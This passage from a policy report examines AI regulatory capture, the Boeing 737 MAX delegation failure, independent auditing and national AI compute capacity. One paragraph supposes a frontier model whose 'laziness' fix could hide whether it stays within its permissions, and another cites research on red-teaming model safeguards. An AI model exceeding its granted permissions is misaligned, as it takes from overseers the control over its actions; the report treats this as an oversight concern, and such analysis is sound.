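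The code fixes some of the Accord's omissions, because the Commission receives the reports and has legal powers to act on them. The public usually sees a summary at most. The drafting process also gave the industry chances to influence the code. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the developers got dedicated workshops with the experts and civil society groups did not. The Commission could fairly reply that the code regulates those developers and that their engineers know what is feasible. Publishing a record of what each side asked for, and which requests succeeded, would let others judge how much the workshops mattered.

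### The standards forum offered to the G7

Brookings wants governments to make the standards of Altman's proposed forum enforceable. Each member could do so by referring to the standards in its national law, as EU law does with European standards, so the forum would not need enforcement powers of its own. A developer that ignored the standards would then have to prove in some other way to each member's regulator, such as Japan's or Canada's, that its model was safe. These laws would cover sales in those countries even if the United States kept the standards voluntary, but they would not cover training or internal use in California.

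The difficulty comes when the forum revises a standard. If Japanese law refers to whatever version is current, a US-led forum is in effect writing law for Japan, and the developers' staff may be drafting it. If the law refers only to the 2027 version, Japan's legislators keep control but must vote again each time testing improves. One compromise is to let new versions take effect automatically after, say, 90 days unless a national regulator objects. That would give each country a real decision, provided its regulator had staff who could understand the revision. The country would also need to know who proposed each change, since a small technical amendment can determine which models pass.

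### How capture happens

Regulatory capture is easy to allege, because a regulator that agrees with an industry may have been captured or may have concluded that the industry was right. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define capture as regulation that industry has deliberately and repeatedly turned away from the public interest. Under that definition, a critic has to show what the public interest required, how the rule departed from it, and that the industry caused the departure. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish the older idea of capture, in which established companies use regulation to keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which they weaken regulation.

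Information is probably the most important route for industry influence in AI. Officials who can't assess an AI system must rely on the developer's account of it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model. They may also rely on the developer's ideas for what to do. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Fatima Faisal Khan, 2026) points out that OpenAI published a complete federal approach in June 2026, when Washington was looking for one. It includes what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into federal ones. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that the important choices should be made through democratic processes. But whoever writes the first full draft influences which choices get considered, even if they sincerely want to help.

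**Funding** can give companies influence over anyone whose income depends on them. This includes auditors, researchers who need the developers' money or computing power, and possibly the industry-funded watchdog that Hassabis proposed. Fees need not cause capture if a statute sets them and no company can withhold payment. The risk is greater when a developer can end a contract after a bad report.

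The prospect of an industry job can affect officials' judgement even if no one has offered them a bribe or a job. A tester who hopes to work for a developer in two years has a reason not to embarrass it now. The same prospect can make testers work harder, because developers want to hire people who find faults. The risk is greatest in jobs where a company would reward how officials use their discretion rather than their skill.

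A **shared outlook** is the hardest route to observe. Regulators and engineers who went to the same universities and read the same papers may come to agree on which risks are serious and which objections are naive. For instance, they might focus on catastrophic cyber attacks and pay little attention to workers or patients who have no connections in the field.

Rules that only large firms can afford to follow benefit those firms, even if officials didn't intend this. Secrecy can have the same effect. In August 2026 the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss how the government would handle frontier models, but it kept the rulebook private, and smaller laboratories objected (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). A laboratory that wasn't at the meeting can't design its next model to meet rules it hasn't seen.

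*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives some evidence on which routes of industry influence people in the field consider most common. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy and how, then counted the interviews in which each kind of influence came up.

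| Kind of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering policymakers towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade |
| Academic capture | 10 | Influencing what researchers study and conclude |
| Information management | 9 | Controlling what policymakers know |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people and firms |
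| Media capture | 7 | Influencing how journalists cover AI |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how common capture is, and the counts record how often people mentioned a kind of influence, not how well it worked. Most of the experts also couldn't observe private meetings. Still, the experts mentioned agenda-setting more often than direct lobbying, which is useful to know because the usual remedies, such as registers of lobbyists, don't cover a company that publishes a good draft first.

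### Sacks's charge against Amodei

Sacks called Amodei's proposed law regulatory capture because of its fixed costs, and arithmetic supports him. If the required tests, staff and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 per cent of it on them, while a company with $50 million would spend 40 per cent. According to AI Central, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

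Amodei's main reply is that small firms would be exempt. With California's revenue threshold of $500 million, the same $20 million would be at most 4 per cent of revenue for any company that had to pay it. That would still disadvantage a company just above the threshold and might discourage one just below it from growing, but it would not shut out start-ups. The reply depends on the threshold in the final law. If Hot Air is right about the low threshold in the lobbyists' draft, Sacks has a much better case against the draft than against the essay.

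Another reply is that a rule can help large companies and still be worth having. Drug trials favour big pharmaceutical firms, and few people would abolish them for that reason. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, Sacks would need to show that Amodei's rules go beyond what public safety requires. He hasn't shown this, but Amodei hasn't shown that they don't, and he has not yet said where the capability thresholds would be.

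Sacks's argument also leaves out corrosive capture, which is closer to what most experts in the study feared. The largest developers can gain from having no binding rules, because they can then release what they like and write their own standards. The Accord gave them something close to that three weeks after OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation. If Amodei's support for strict rules is suspect because it may be selfish, companies that get lenient rules deserve at least as much suspicion.

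### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as a model for AI, can't employ enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so US law lets it appoint employees of the companies it regulates to do some of the checking. For many years FAA staff chose these people individually and supervised them. Under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and its own managers supervised them. By the time of the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees were doing this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

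For the MAX, Boeing updated an older aircraft by fitting larger engines further forward, which could make the nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought to raise it.

The FAA's failure began with how it decided what to delegate. Regulators review the new and risky parts of a design themselves and delegate the routine ones, but they depend on the manufacturer to tell them which parts are new. In its final report on the MAX (2020), the US House transportation committee described a 2013 Boeing meeting at which employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training. They decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing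 had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so it had a commercial reason to avoid that training.

Boeing later made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

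The committee found that four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator test that they did not report to the agency. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Certification rules assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA, 39 per cent said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting it.

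Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a MAX, crashed in March 2019, killing 157. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other large aviation regulators had done so.

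A frontier developer's internal safety team is in a similar position to Boeing's unit. Developers also describe their own models to the government, and can present a dangerous change as an ordinary improvement. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra's reduced "laziness" sounds like a routine upgrade. An evaluator who heard only that might not have spent the available time testing whether the model stayed within its permissions.

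Delegation did not ruin aviation safety in general, and American airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025. But the FAA misjudged the MAX even though it had advantages that AI regulators lack: decades of accident reports, detailed standards, and the power to keep an airliner from carrying passengers by refusing to certify it. A government that delegates AI testing with few standards and no power to refuse approval should therefore expect to miss more.

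Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf, those employees can speak to FAA staff directly, and the FAA can't delegate some safety-critical decisions until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them. But in February 2024 an expert panel set up by Congress reported that Boeing's arrangements still made retaliation against these employees possible, for example through their pay. Direct access to the FAA protects them only partly while the company sets their salaries.

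### Making oversight independent

How auditors are chosen and paid can affect what they report. Suppose an auditor expects $10 million in future fees from a developer, and a critical report would create a 50 per cent chance of losing them. Reporting honestly would then cost the auditor $5 million on average. If a falsely favourable report has only a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, the auditor would have to lose more than $100 million on discovery for honesty to be more profitable. If public inspectors repeat enough audits to raise that chance to 50 per cent, a loss of just over $10 million is enough. And if a public body assigns auditors for fixed terms that a developer can't renew or cut short, the auditor has no future fees to protect.

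An experiment in India tested nearly this set of changes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a plant as complying, and the plants then polluted less.

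This is strong evidence that the payment system matters, but AI audits are harder to check. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and compare the two numbers, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether an AI safeguard is adequate. Repeat checks would have to concentrate on facts, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and saw the records it needed. Random assignment also works badly if only five firms understand the systems and some of them already work for the developers. A public body could choose among qualified firms for three-year terms and pay them from a levy on developers. Gomez's example of the credit-rating agencies suggests a similar arrangement.

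Limits on changing jobs would reduce the influence AI companies have over officials who hope to work for them, but would also deter some recruits. Under an American law passed after the Enron scandal, an audit firm can't audit a company for a year after one of the auditors on that account becomes its chief financial officer or takes a similar post. Governments could apply a similar rule to testers and the developers they have tested. If a developer would pay a tester $1 million a year, a one-year ban might cost that person most of $1 million, so a broad ban would make government work, which already pays poorly, even less attractive. A narrower rule could let officials take research jobs but bar them from handling the models they had tested, or from lobbying their former colleagues. Congress could also pay people during the ban, and the expense would be small compared with the harm from a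 failed evaluation.

Letting third parties test AI models makes oversight less dependent on a few appointed evaluators, and makes it harder for developers to rely on lenient auditors of their choosing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argues that developers' terms of use discourage independent safety research, because researchers who try to break a model's safeguards may lose their accounts or be sued. It proposes that companies promise not to suspend or sue researchers who follow responsible disclosure rules. Such research can't replace inspection inside a company, because it reaches only released models and attackers might pose as researchers.

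Appointed evaluators also need a way to tell the government what they find. AI Central reported that the FTC planned to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that had examined several of the year's incidents. A legal demand can override a confidentiality agreement, but it may also make companies more reluctant to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. That is a reason to require companies by law to give evaluators access before relying on them as witnesses.

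All of this still requires a public body that can overrule the company. The Accord provides none. Illinois's audits can't by themselves stop a model, and the EU can restrict one only after its own process. A power to overrule may also go unused, as happened at the FAA after the first crash. Legislators could reduce that risk by setting a deadline. If an auditor reported a serious danger, the regulator would have a fixed number of days to restrict the model or publish its reasons for not doing so, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Under this rule, the FAA would have had to explain publicly, before the second crash, why an estimate of 15 more fatal accidents did not justify grounding the aircraft.

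## Compute, models and researchers: what a national capability requires

A country's threat to ban a foreign company's model is more credible if the country can run an alternative. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Washington think tank CNAS, lists 185 government-backed projects meant to provide that ability. Infrastructure such as data centres makes up 59 per cent of them, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment, a total that combines money already spent with money only announced.

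In October 2026 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, warned that without urgent action Britain risked becoming a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). The council wants Britain to keep its access to the best foreign systems and build some capability of its own. The cost of that capability depends on its purpose, because training a frontier model takes hundreds of times more chips than keeping a hospital's software running through a dispute.

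### Who can cut off each layer

An AI service depends on six layers, and different people can withhold each of them.

| Layer | Who can withhold it | What still works the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Grid operators, planners, foreign fuel suppliers | Whatever backup generators can run |
| Chips | The US government, Nvidia, manufacturers in Taiwan | Every chip already installed |
| Data centres | The owner, who can cancel or close a site | Other sites in the country |
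| Cloud operator | The operator or its home government | Services that the customer has already copied elsewhere |
| Weights | The developer or its home government | Any copy the country already holds |
| Research staff | The researchers themselves, and employers who outbid | Existing models, but not the ability to build better ones |

A country has most control over its power supply, but it can't expand a grid quickly. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that limited grids, scarce water and poor connections keep AI systems out of some regions however good the software is. Britain aims to have 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, but the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* judged in 2025 that the country was building too slowly to reach that target. High energy prices can also drive projects away. OpenAI dropped a planned data centre in north-east England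 in April 2026 partly because of energy costs, according to Raconteur's *Locai Labs and Civo Sign Deal*.

Washington has more practice controlling chips than any other layer of AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that US export rules delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. But a country cut off from new chips can keep using the ones it has, so a ban hurts it gradually, as its hardware fails and other countries buy faster chips.

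Data centres built in a country still depend on the investor's plans. Britain's technology deal with the United States, signed during President Trump's state visit, promised £150 billion of investment but was reportedly on hold by July 2026, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

A cloud operator can act much faster, because it controls the accounts through which customers reach their data and software. The World Bank estimates that the United States provides 87 per cent of the world's cloud computing exports. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said that five companies controlled 70 per cent of global AI compute, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier (Kendall, in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*). Even the British intelligence agencies GCHQ and MI5 reportedly store secrets on Amazon's platform (Oxford Internet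 Institute, *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*).

The June 2026 directive against Anthropic showed how quickly a country can lose access to weights held abroad. Close allies may also have to wait for access. Leading laboratories asked that AISI receive their models for testing only after its American counterpart had checked them, according to UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI*, citing The Guardian.

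### Three questions about compute

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide compute sovereignty into three questions in their paper on the subject (listed in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权*): how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are in them.

They answered these questions for nine large public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market. They counted "cloud regions", which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions had AI chips, spread across 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions, China 22 and the EU 27. In 24 of the 33 countries, the hardware was good enough to train models. The other nine had chips suited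 only to inference, which means running an already trained model. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one.

An earlier census by the same research group led to the terms "Compute North" for countries that can develop AI, "Compute South" for those that can mainly run it, and "Compute Desert" for the rest, as *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) explains.

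The second question rules out most of the 33 countries, because only the United States, China and a handful of European states have data centres on their territory run by a domestic provider in the census. The third rules out nearly all the rest, because most of the chips came from Nvidia and most of the manufacturing took place in Taiwan. Chinese and American cloud companies have begun to invest in their own chip designs.

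The census in *The geography of AI compute* is better evidence of which countries lack AI compute than of which have the most. The researchers collected the data from providers' websites and customer interfaces, which show the types of chip on offer in each region but not how many, so a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with tens of thousands. The census also omits smaller local providers, university supercomputers and the private sites where some frontier developers train their models.

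A government's priorities depend on what it fears. Having data centres on its own territory helps most in a shortage, when foreign data centres may serve their own customers first. The operator's nationality matters more if the threat is a foreign court order or sanctions, and chip supply matters most in an embargo that lasts for years. Each remedy also has drawbacks. Hawkins and her colleagues point out that attracting data centres means giving up electricity, water and land.

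### How far a national supercomputer goes

Isambard-AI in Bristol is Britain's most powerful public AI supercomputer. The government put £225 million into it, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*, and it has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The time it needs for a training run is:

time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved)

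A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would take the machine a little over seven years if it achieved 40 per cent of its peak speed. Each chip peaks at about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual precision for training. At 40 per cent of peak, the whole machine performs about 2.2 × 10^18 operations a second and would finish the run in 2.3 × 10^8 seconds.

Epoch AI, a research group, ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts (*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*). If it used the same chips as Isambard-AI and each needed 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the site could run about 630,000 of them.

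| Training run | Operations | Isambard-AI | A 946 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's A.X K1 (estimate) | 2 × 10^24 | 11 days | 2 hours |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 54 days | 11 hours |
| Frontier run assumed here | 5 × 10^26 | 7.4 years | 23 days |
| A run twice that size | 10^27 | 15 years | 46 days |

These figures assume that one project has the whole machine and that nothing breaks. They also cover only the final run, and developers use a great deal of compute on experiments beforehand. 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve the times. Colossus 2 would probably be faster than the table suggests, because newer chips do more work for each unit of power. Frontier developers seldom publish the size of their runs, so 5 × 10^26 is also an assumption. If the leading models already use about 10^27, as the claim about Anthropic's draft legislation implied, the last row is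 the better estimate.

The Korean model's training run provides a check on the 40 per cent figure. Training is commonly estimated to take six operations for each active parameter (a number in the model used to produce a given piece of output) per token (a short piece of text). CNAS gives 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, which makes about 2 × 10^24 operations. SK Telecom, which led the work, used between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days. This implies that the chips ran at between 21 and 31 per cent of their 16-bit peak. At 25 per cent, Isambard-AI would need almost 12 years for the frontier run.

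The gap is also likely to widen. Hawkins and her colleagues cite 2022 research finding that the compute used for frontier training doubles about every six months. If that continued from December 2026 to the middle of 2030, the compute for a frontier run would grow 128-fold. Britain plans to open a new £750 million national supercomputer in 2030, which on that trend would have to be 128 times as fast as Isambard-AI just to keep the wait at seven years. Limits on money and electricity will probably slow the trend before then, but a machine of that price would still be far behind.

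### Three goals at very different prices

**Training at the frontier** is the most expensive goal. To finish the 5 × 10^26 run in 100 days, a government would need about 146,000 chips of Isambard-AI's kind. At an assumed £30,000 each, the chips would cost £4.4 billion, not including a building, electricity or staff. The British government has committed up to £2 billion for all public compute between now and 2030, according to its *UK Compute Roadmap*. The EU has proposed "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. One could do the run in about five months if the EU gave the whole site to a single project. A country that trained a frontier model would have to pay again to train the next one.

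**Adapting and hosting an open-weight model** costs far less. The developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. A government can then fine-tune it by briefly continuing its training on the government's own material, such as legal texts or text in a minority language. Fine-tuning a model the size of A.X K1 on a billion tokens takes one ten-thousandth as many operations as the original training. Hosting is also manageable. A.X K1's 519 billion total parameters fill about 519 gigabytes at one byte each. A standard server with eight of the chips SK Telecom used has about 1,120 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and the users' requests.

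Most governments with model projects build on open-weight models. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose which model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama family. A developer cannot withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, but it can stop releasing new ones.

A government that takes this route lags behind the frontier. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* reports Xiaomi's claim in late September 2026 that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of other open-weight models. Artificial Analysis gave the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, a 58. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly matched GPT-6 Astra on one index and came out two to three months after it. The best open models therefore seem to be a few months behind a leading American model and somewhat further behind the very best,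 though a government should compare the models on its own work.

Both of those open models are Chinese. George Williamson, head of Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, considers dependence on Chinese systems a risk because they may not fit British values. A downloaded model can't send data to Beijing from a computer with no outside connection, but it may still give slanted answers or contain faults that testers miss.

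**Keeping essential services running** is a narrower goal, because a fallback has to cover only the work that can't wait. Giacomelli (2026), in *After DSIT, Britain’s next AI test is sovereignty*, argues that Britain needs operational control of the AI behind its public services. A fallback might need little hardware. For example, if 100,000 health workers each made 20 requests a day, at 2,000 tokens per request, they would use 4 billion tokens a day. Demand would reach roughly 140,000 tokens a second if the busiest hour were three times the average. If one eight-chip server handles 5,000 tokens a second, the service would need 28 servers, or 224 chips. These would cost about £7 million at the earlier price and equal 4 per cent of Isambard-AI. A second set in another city would double the cost.

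Hardware is the easier part of a fallback. Staff also have to connect the fallback to patient records, check its answers and practise switching to it, or it will fail when they need it. For some work, a trained clerk with a telephone is enough. Defending computer networks is the hardest case, because attackers may be using the newest models and a defence several months out of date could miss the weaknesses they find.

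### What national programmes have bought

Britain launched its £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026. The fund typically invests £1 million to £10 million in a company, and it can also offer faster visas for recruits and up to 1 million GPU hours on public supercomputers. A GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour. All of Isambard-AI would use up a million GPU hours in less than eight days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is not quite enough computing to train A.X K1.

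By July the fund had bought stakes in four companies, including a drug discovery firm and a developer of new materials. In November it backed Fractile, which designs AI chips in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The latest Budget added £140 million. Some venture capitalists have dismissed the fund as tiny by world standards and see electricity prices and slow grid connections as bigger obstacles.

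Cosine, a London company founded in 2023, is building the fund's best-known model, Lumen Sovereign. Cosine calls it Britain's first sovereign frontier model and plans to train it from scratch on Isambard-AI, using its own datasets. BT, Lloyds, BAE Systems and other large organisations have agreed to help design it, according to Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026). Customers would run it on their own computers, offline if necessary. Planned uses include cyber defence, money-laundering checks and healthcare administration.

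By the definition used in this report, Lumen Sovereign is very unlikely to be a frontier model. Even with all of Isambard-AI from the announcement on 8 June until the end of the year, Cosine could have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations, less than a tenth of the frontier run in the table. The model may still be excellent at the tasks Cosine has chosen, since good specialist data can partly make up for a lack of compute. Cosine aimed to have it ready by the end of 2026. On 28 October, techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described it as in development, so there were no results to judge.

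Britain is spending more on hardware. The £1.1 billion plan that Kendall announced in June includes the supercomputer for 2030, according to DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. Of the £750 million for that machine, £400 million is for chips. This includes £150 million promised in advance for new designs from start-ups and other British firms, which gives a young company a customer before it has a product. The government says it wants "greater control and greater leverage over the issues that matter most" (UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*). A British chip that other countries needed would provide some leverage, though its designers would still depend on foreign factories to make it.

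South Korea has a finished model, A.X K1, which came out of a government programme to train models from scratch. SK Telecom bought the chips itself. Anyone can download the weights and use them commercially, so a Korean hospital could keep running the model even if SK Telecom stopped supporting it. The training run was far smaller than a frontier run, but the country now has a team that has trained a large model from beginning to end.

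Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud has a larger budget than Isambard-AI, at $3.54 billion, and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer type than Isambard-AI's. The budget works out to as much as $885,000 per chip, far more than the hardware could plausibly cost, so most of it must be for other things, such as software and services. The cloud is meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate, but an American company operates it.

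| Programme | Where the hardware stands | Who runs it | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | Britain | University of Bristol | Nvidia |
| A.X K1 | South Korea | SK Telecom | Nvidia |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | Oracle | Nvidia |

If the US government ordered American companies to stop serving all three countries, Bristol and Seoul could keep using the chips they have. Abu Dhabi would first have to find someone else to run its cloud.

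The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. Several levels make more sense than a single label, because a town's parking permits don't need the same protection as its police files. The number of providers that qualify for the top level depends on its requirements. American companies can already offer servers in Europe, but fewer providers could show that no foreign government can give them orders. If the top level also required European AI chips, public bodies would have almost nothing to buy. The Act has not yet changed what any ministry buys.

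### Where researchers train and work

A country can buy chips and download weights, but it needs experienced researchers to build the next model or to understand why the current one fails. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute, traced the careers of people whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 per cent had earned their first degree in China and 18 per cent in the United States, but 42 per cent worked in the United States and 28 per cent in China. The figures are four years old and cover only people who publish, and frontier developers now publish less often. They still show that the country that pays for a researcher's education often doesn't get the benefit.

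People leave for better pay, as government testing bodies have found, but also for more compute. A researcher testing an idea at one-hundredth of the scale of the frontier run would need the whole of Isambard-AI for 27 days. No university can give one person that much compute, while a frontier developer can run the experiment in an afternoon. According to ITPro's article on the Oxford study, developing countries lose talented developers to places with more infrastructure. National supercomputers may therefore be more valuable for keeping researchers than for any model trained on them, provided the operators give a few ambitious projects a large share instead of giving everyone a little.

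Britain's hardware plan includes £45 million for doctoral training, undergraduate bursaries and similar programmes, bringing its support for chip industry skills to £80 million, according to Verdict's *UK government launches $1.5bn strategy to boost AI hardware*. If a doctorate costs about £100,000, the £45 million would pay for 450 at most. That many graduates would be useful in a small field, but they are not obliged to stay.

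Researchers who stay in the country may still work under foreign direction. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and employs many of Britain's best AI researchers, but Google has owned it since 2014 and decides what it builds. The three questions about compute also apply to researchers: where they live, who employs them and whose machines they use. Britain still benefits from having them nearby, because some leave to start companies. David Silver, who led a research team at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, and the Sovereign AI Fund has invested in it. Skilled people willing to stay and build companies are probably the most durable part of a national capability and the part a ministry is least able to create by order.

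### Sovereignty as a service

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told a Paris audience in November 2023 that every country needs to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia now reportedly earns about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue, from such projects. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls this business "sovereignty as a service" and argues that the companies selling it are also shaping what governments mean by sovereignty.

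Meinhardt and colleagues, at Stanford University, examined what Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this name. They found that the products increase domestic control over data and infrastructure, but often change how a country depends on these companies without ending that dependence. A government that builds everything on Nvidia's chips and software would have to rewrite a lot of code to switch to another supplier. One that takes OpenAI's national package gets ChatGPT in its own language, with data stored in the country, but can't inspect or modify the model.

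They sort the "sovereign clouds" on sale into three tiers, which differ most in what would happen if Washington ordered the supplier to stop.

In the first, the American company owns and runs everything and adds protective software. Customers can sometimes keep the encryption keys themselves, which stops the company from reading their data but not from closing the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues observe that, by making this promise, the companies in effect admit they could receive such an order.

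In the second tier, a local company runs the American technology. The French defence group Thales majority-owns S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software, and Bleu, a similar French venture, uses Microsoft's. Local staff could probably keep such a service running for a while, but without updates it would become less secure each month.

The third tier is a separate system inside the customer's own buildings, with no link to the supplier's network. The main buyers are armies and intelligence agencies. This tier should withstand an order better than the other tiers, but there are doubts about whether every system sold as disconnected really is.

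Sovereign controls have economic costs beyond their purchase price. Whyman (2025) argues in *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* that they slow growth and reduce innovation, which makes the economies that use them less competitive. A country that required them for every application could end up poorer and no better able to influence the decisions of AI companies in California.

CNAS puts the critics' point most sharply, writing that a country that builds data centres to escape American clouds only moves its exposure to another layer of American technology. This is true, but the move can still be worthwhile. An operator can close a cloud account in an afternoon, while a ban on new chips takes years to do its full damage. In those years a government can negotiate, find other suppliers or wait for an election in the country that imposed the ban.

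*Programmable Sovereignty* names this approach and proposes that countries share a deliberately small amount of compute, enough to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. It argues that if a country has no fallback, whoever controls the compute can ignore its rules when they matter most. Control over infrastructure also helps in ordinary times. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), at Cambridge, argues that a state needs access to weights, training data and decision logic to check the hundreds of AI systems already used in hospitals, welfare offices and councils. At present, it says, the state gets this access only if the vendor agrees.

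A government can weigh spending on partial control as it would weigh buying insurance. The June directive kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days. Suppose losing a model would cost a country's essential services £20 million a day, and a fallback would prevent £16 million of that. Over 18 days, the fallback would save £288 million. At £10 million a year, it would pay for itself if such an interruption came more than once in 29 years. At £100 million a year, the interruption would have to come about once every three years. The case is therefore strong for a modest fallback covering a few vital services, but it weakens as the government adds applications it could do without for three weeks.

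## How countries without frontier laboratories secure access and influence

A country without a frontier developer can be denied access to a model in two ways. The company may choose not to offer it there, or the host state may order the company to stop offering it. The country's voters have no say in either decision. European banks faced both obstacles with Anthropic's Mythos. According to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026), none of them had received the model when the US directive of 12 June 2026 barred all foreigners from using it.

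Three days later the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in Évian-les-Bains. They had already planned to discuss AI, and the directive became a main topic.

### The "trusted partners" idea

Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Making China the elephant in the room*, that the other six governments were "quite annoyed and upset". Around the opening dinner, delegates raised the directive with Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued it. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the American models despite the ban. At Évian the phrase meant foreigners with an exemption, but the June executive order uses it for organisations that receive a model before its public release.

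The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China. Officials published no criteria. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* predicts that a partner would have to accept American conditions on use and oversight, as foreign buyers of advanced chips do. Some allies would then get broad access, some limited access and some none. Washington could also end an exemption as quickly as it had granted it, so a partner would have no control over whether it could keep using a model.

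European leaders argued that sharing would benefit the United States too. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, pointed out that the European and American financial systems are connected, so an attack on a European bank could harm American ones. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries, but added that Europe had to catch up, according to The National. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reported that President Macron of France said nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment. His was the best of these arguments because customers who fear a cut-off will look for other suppliers even if no government carries out a threat.

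Macron had also spoken to China's president, Xi Jinping, before the summit. Matt Pearl, an analyst at a Washington think tank, told Osmonbekov that this was an attempt to play China off against the United States. The tactic was risky, since a government that wants Washington to call it trustworthy gains little by seeming close to Beijing.

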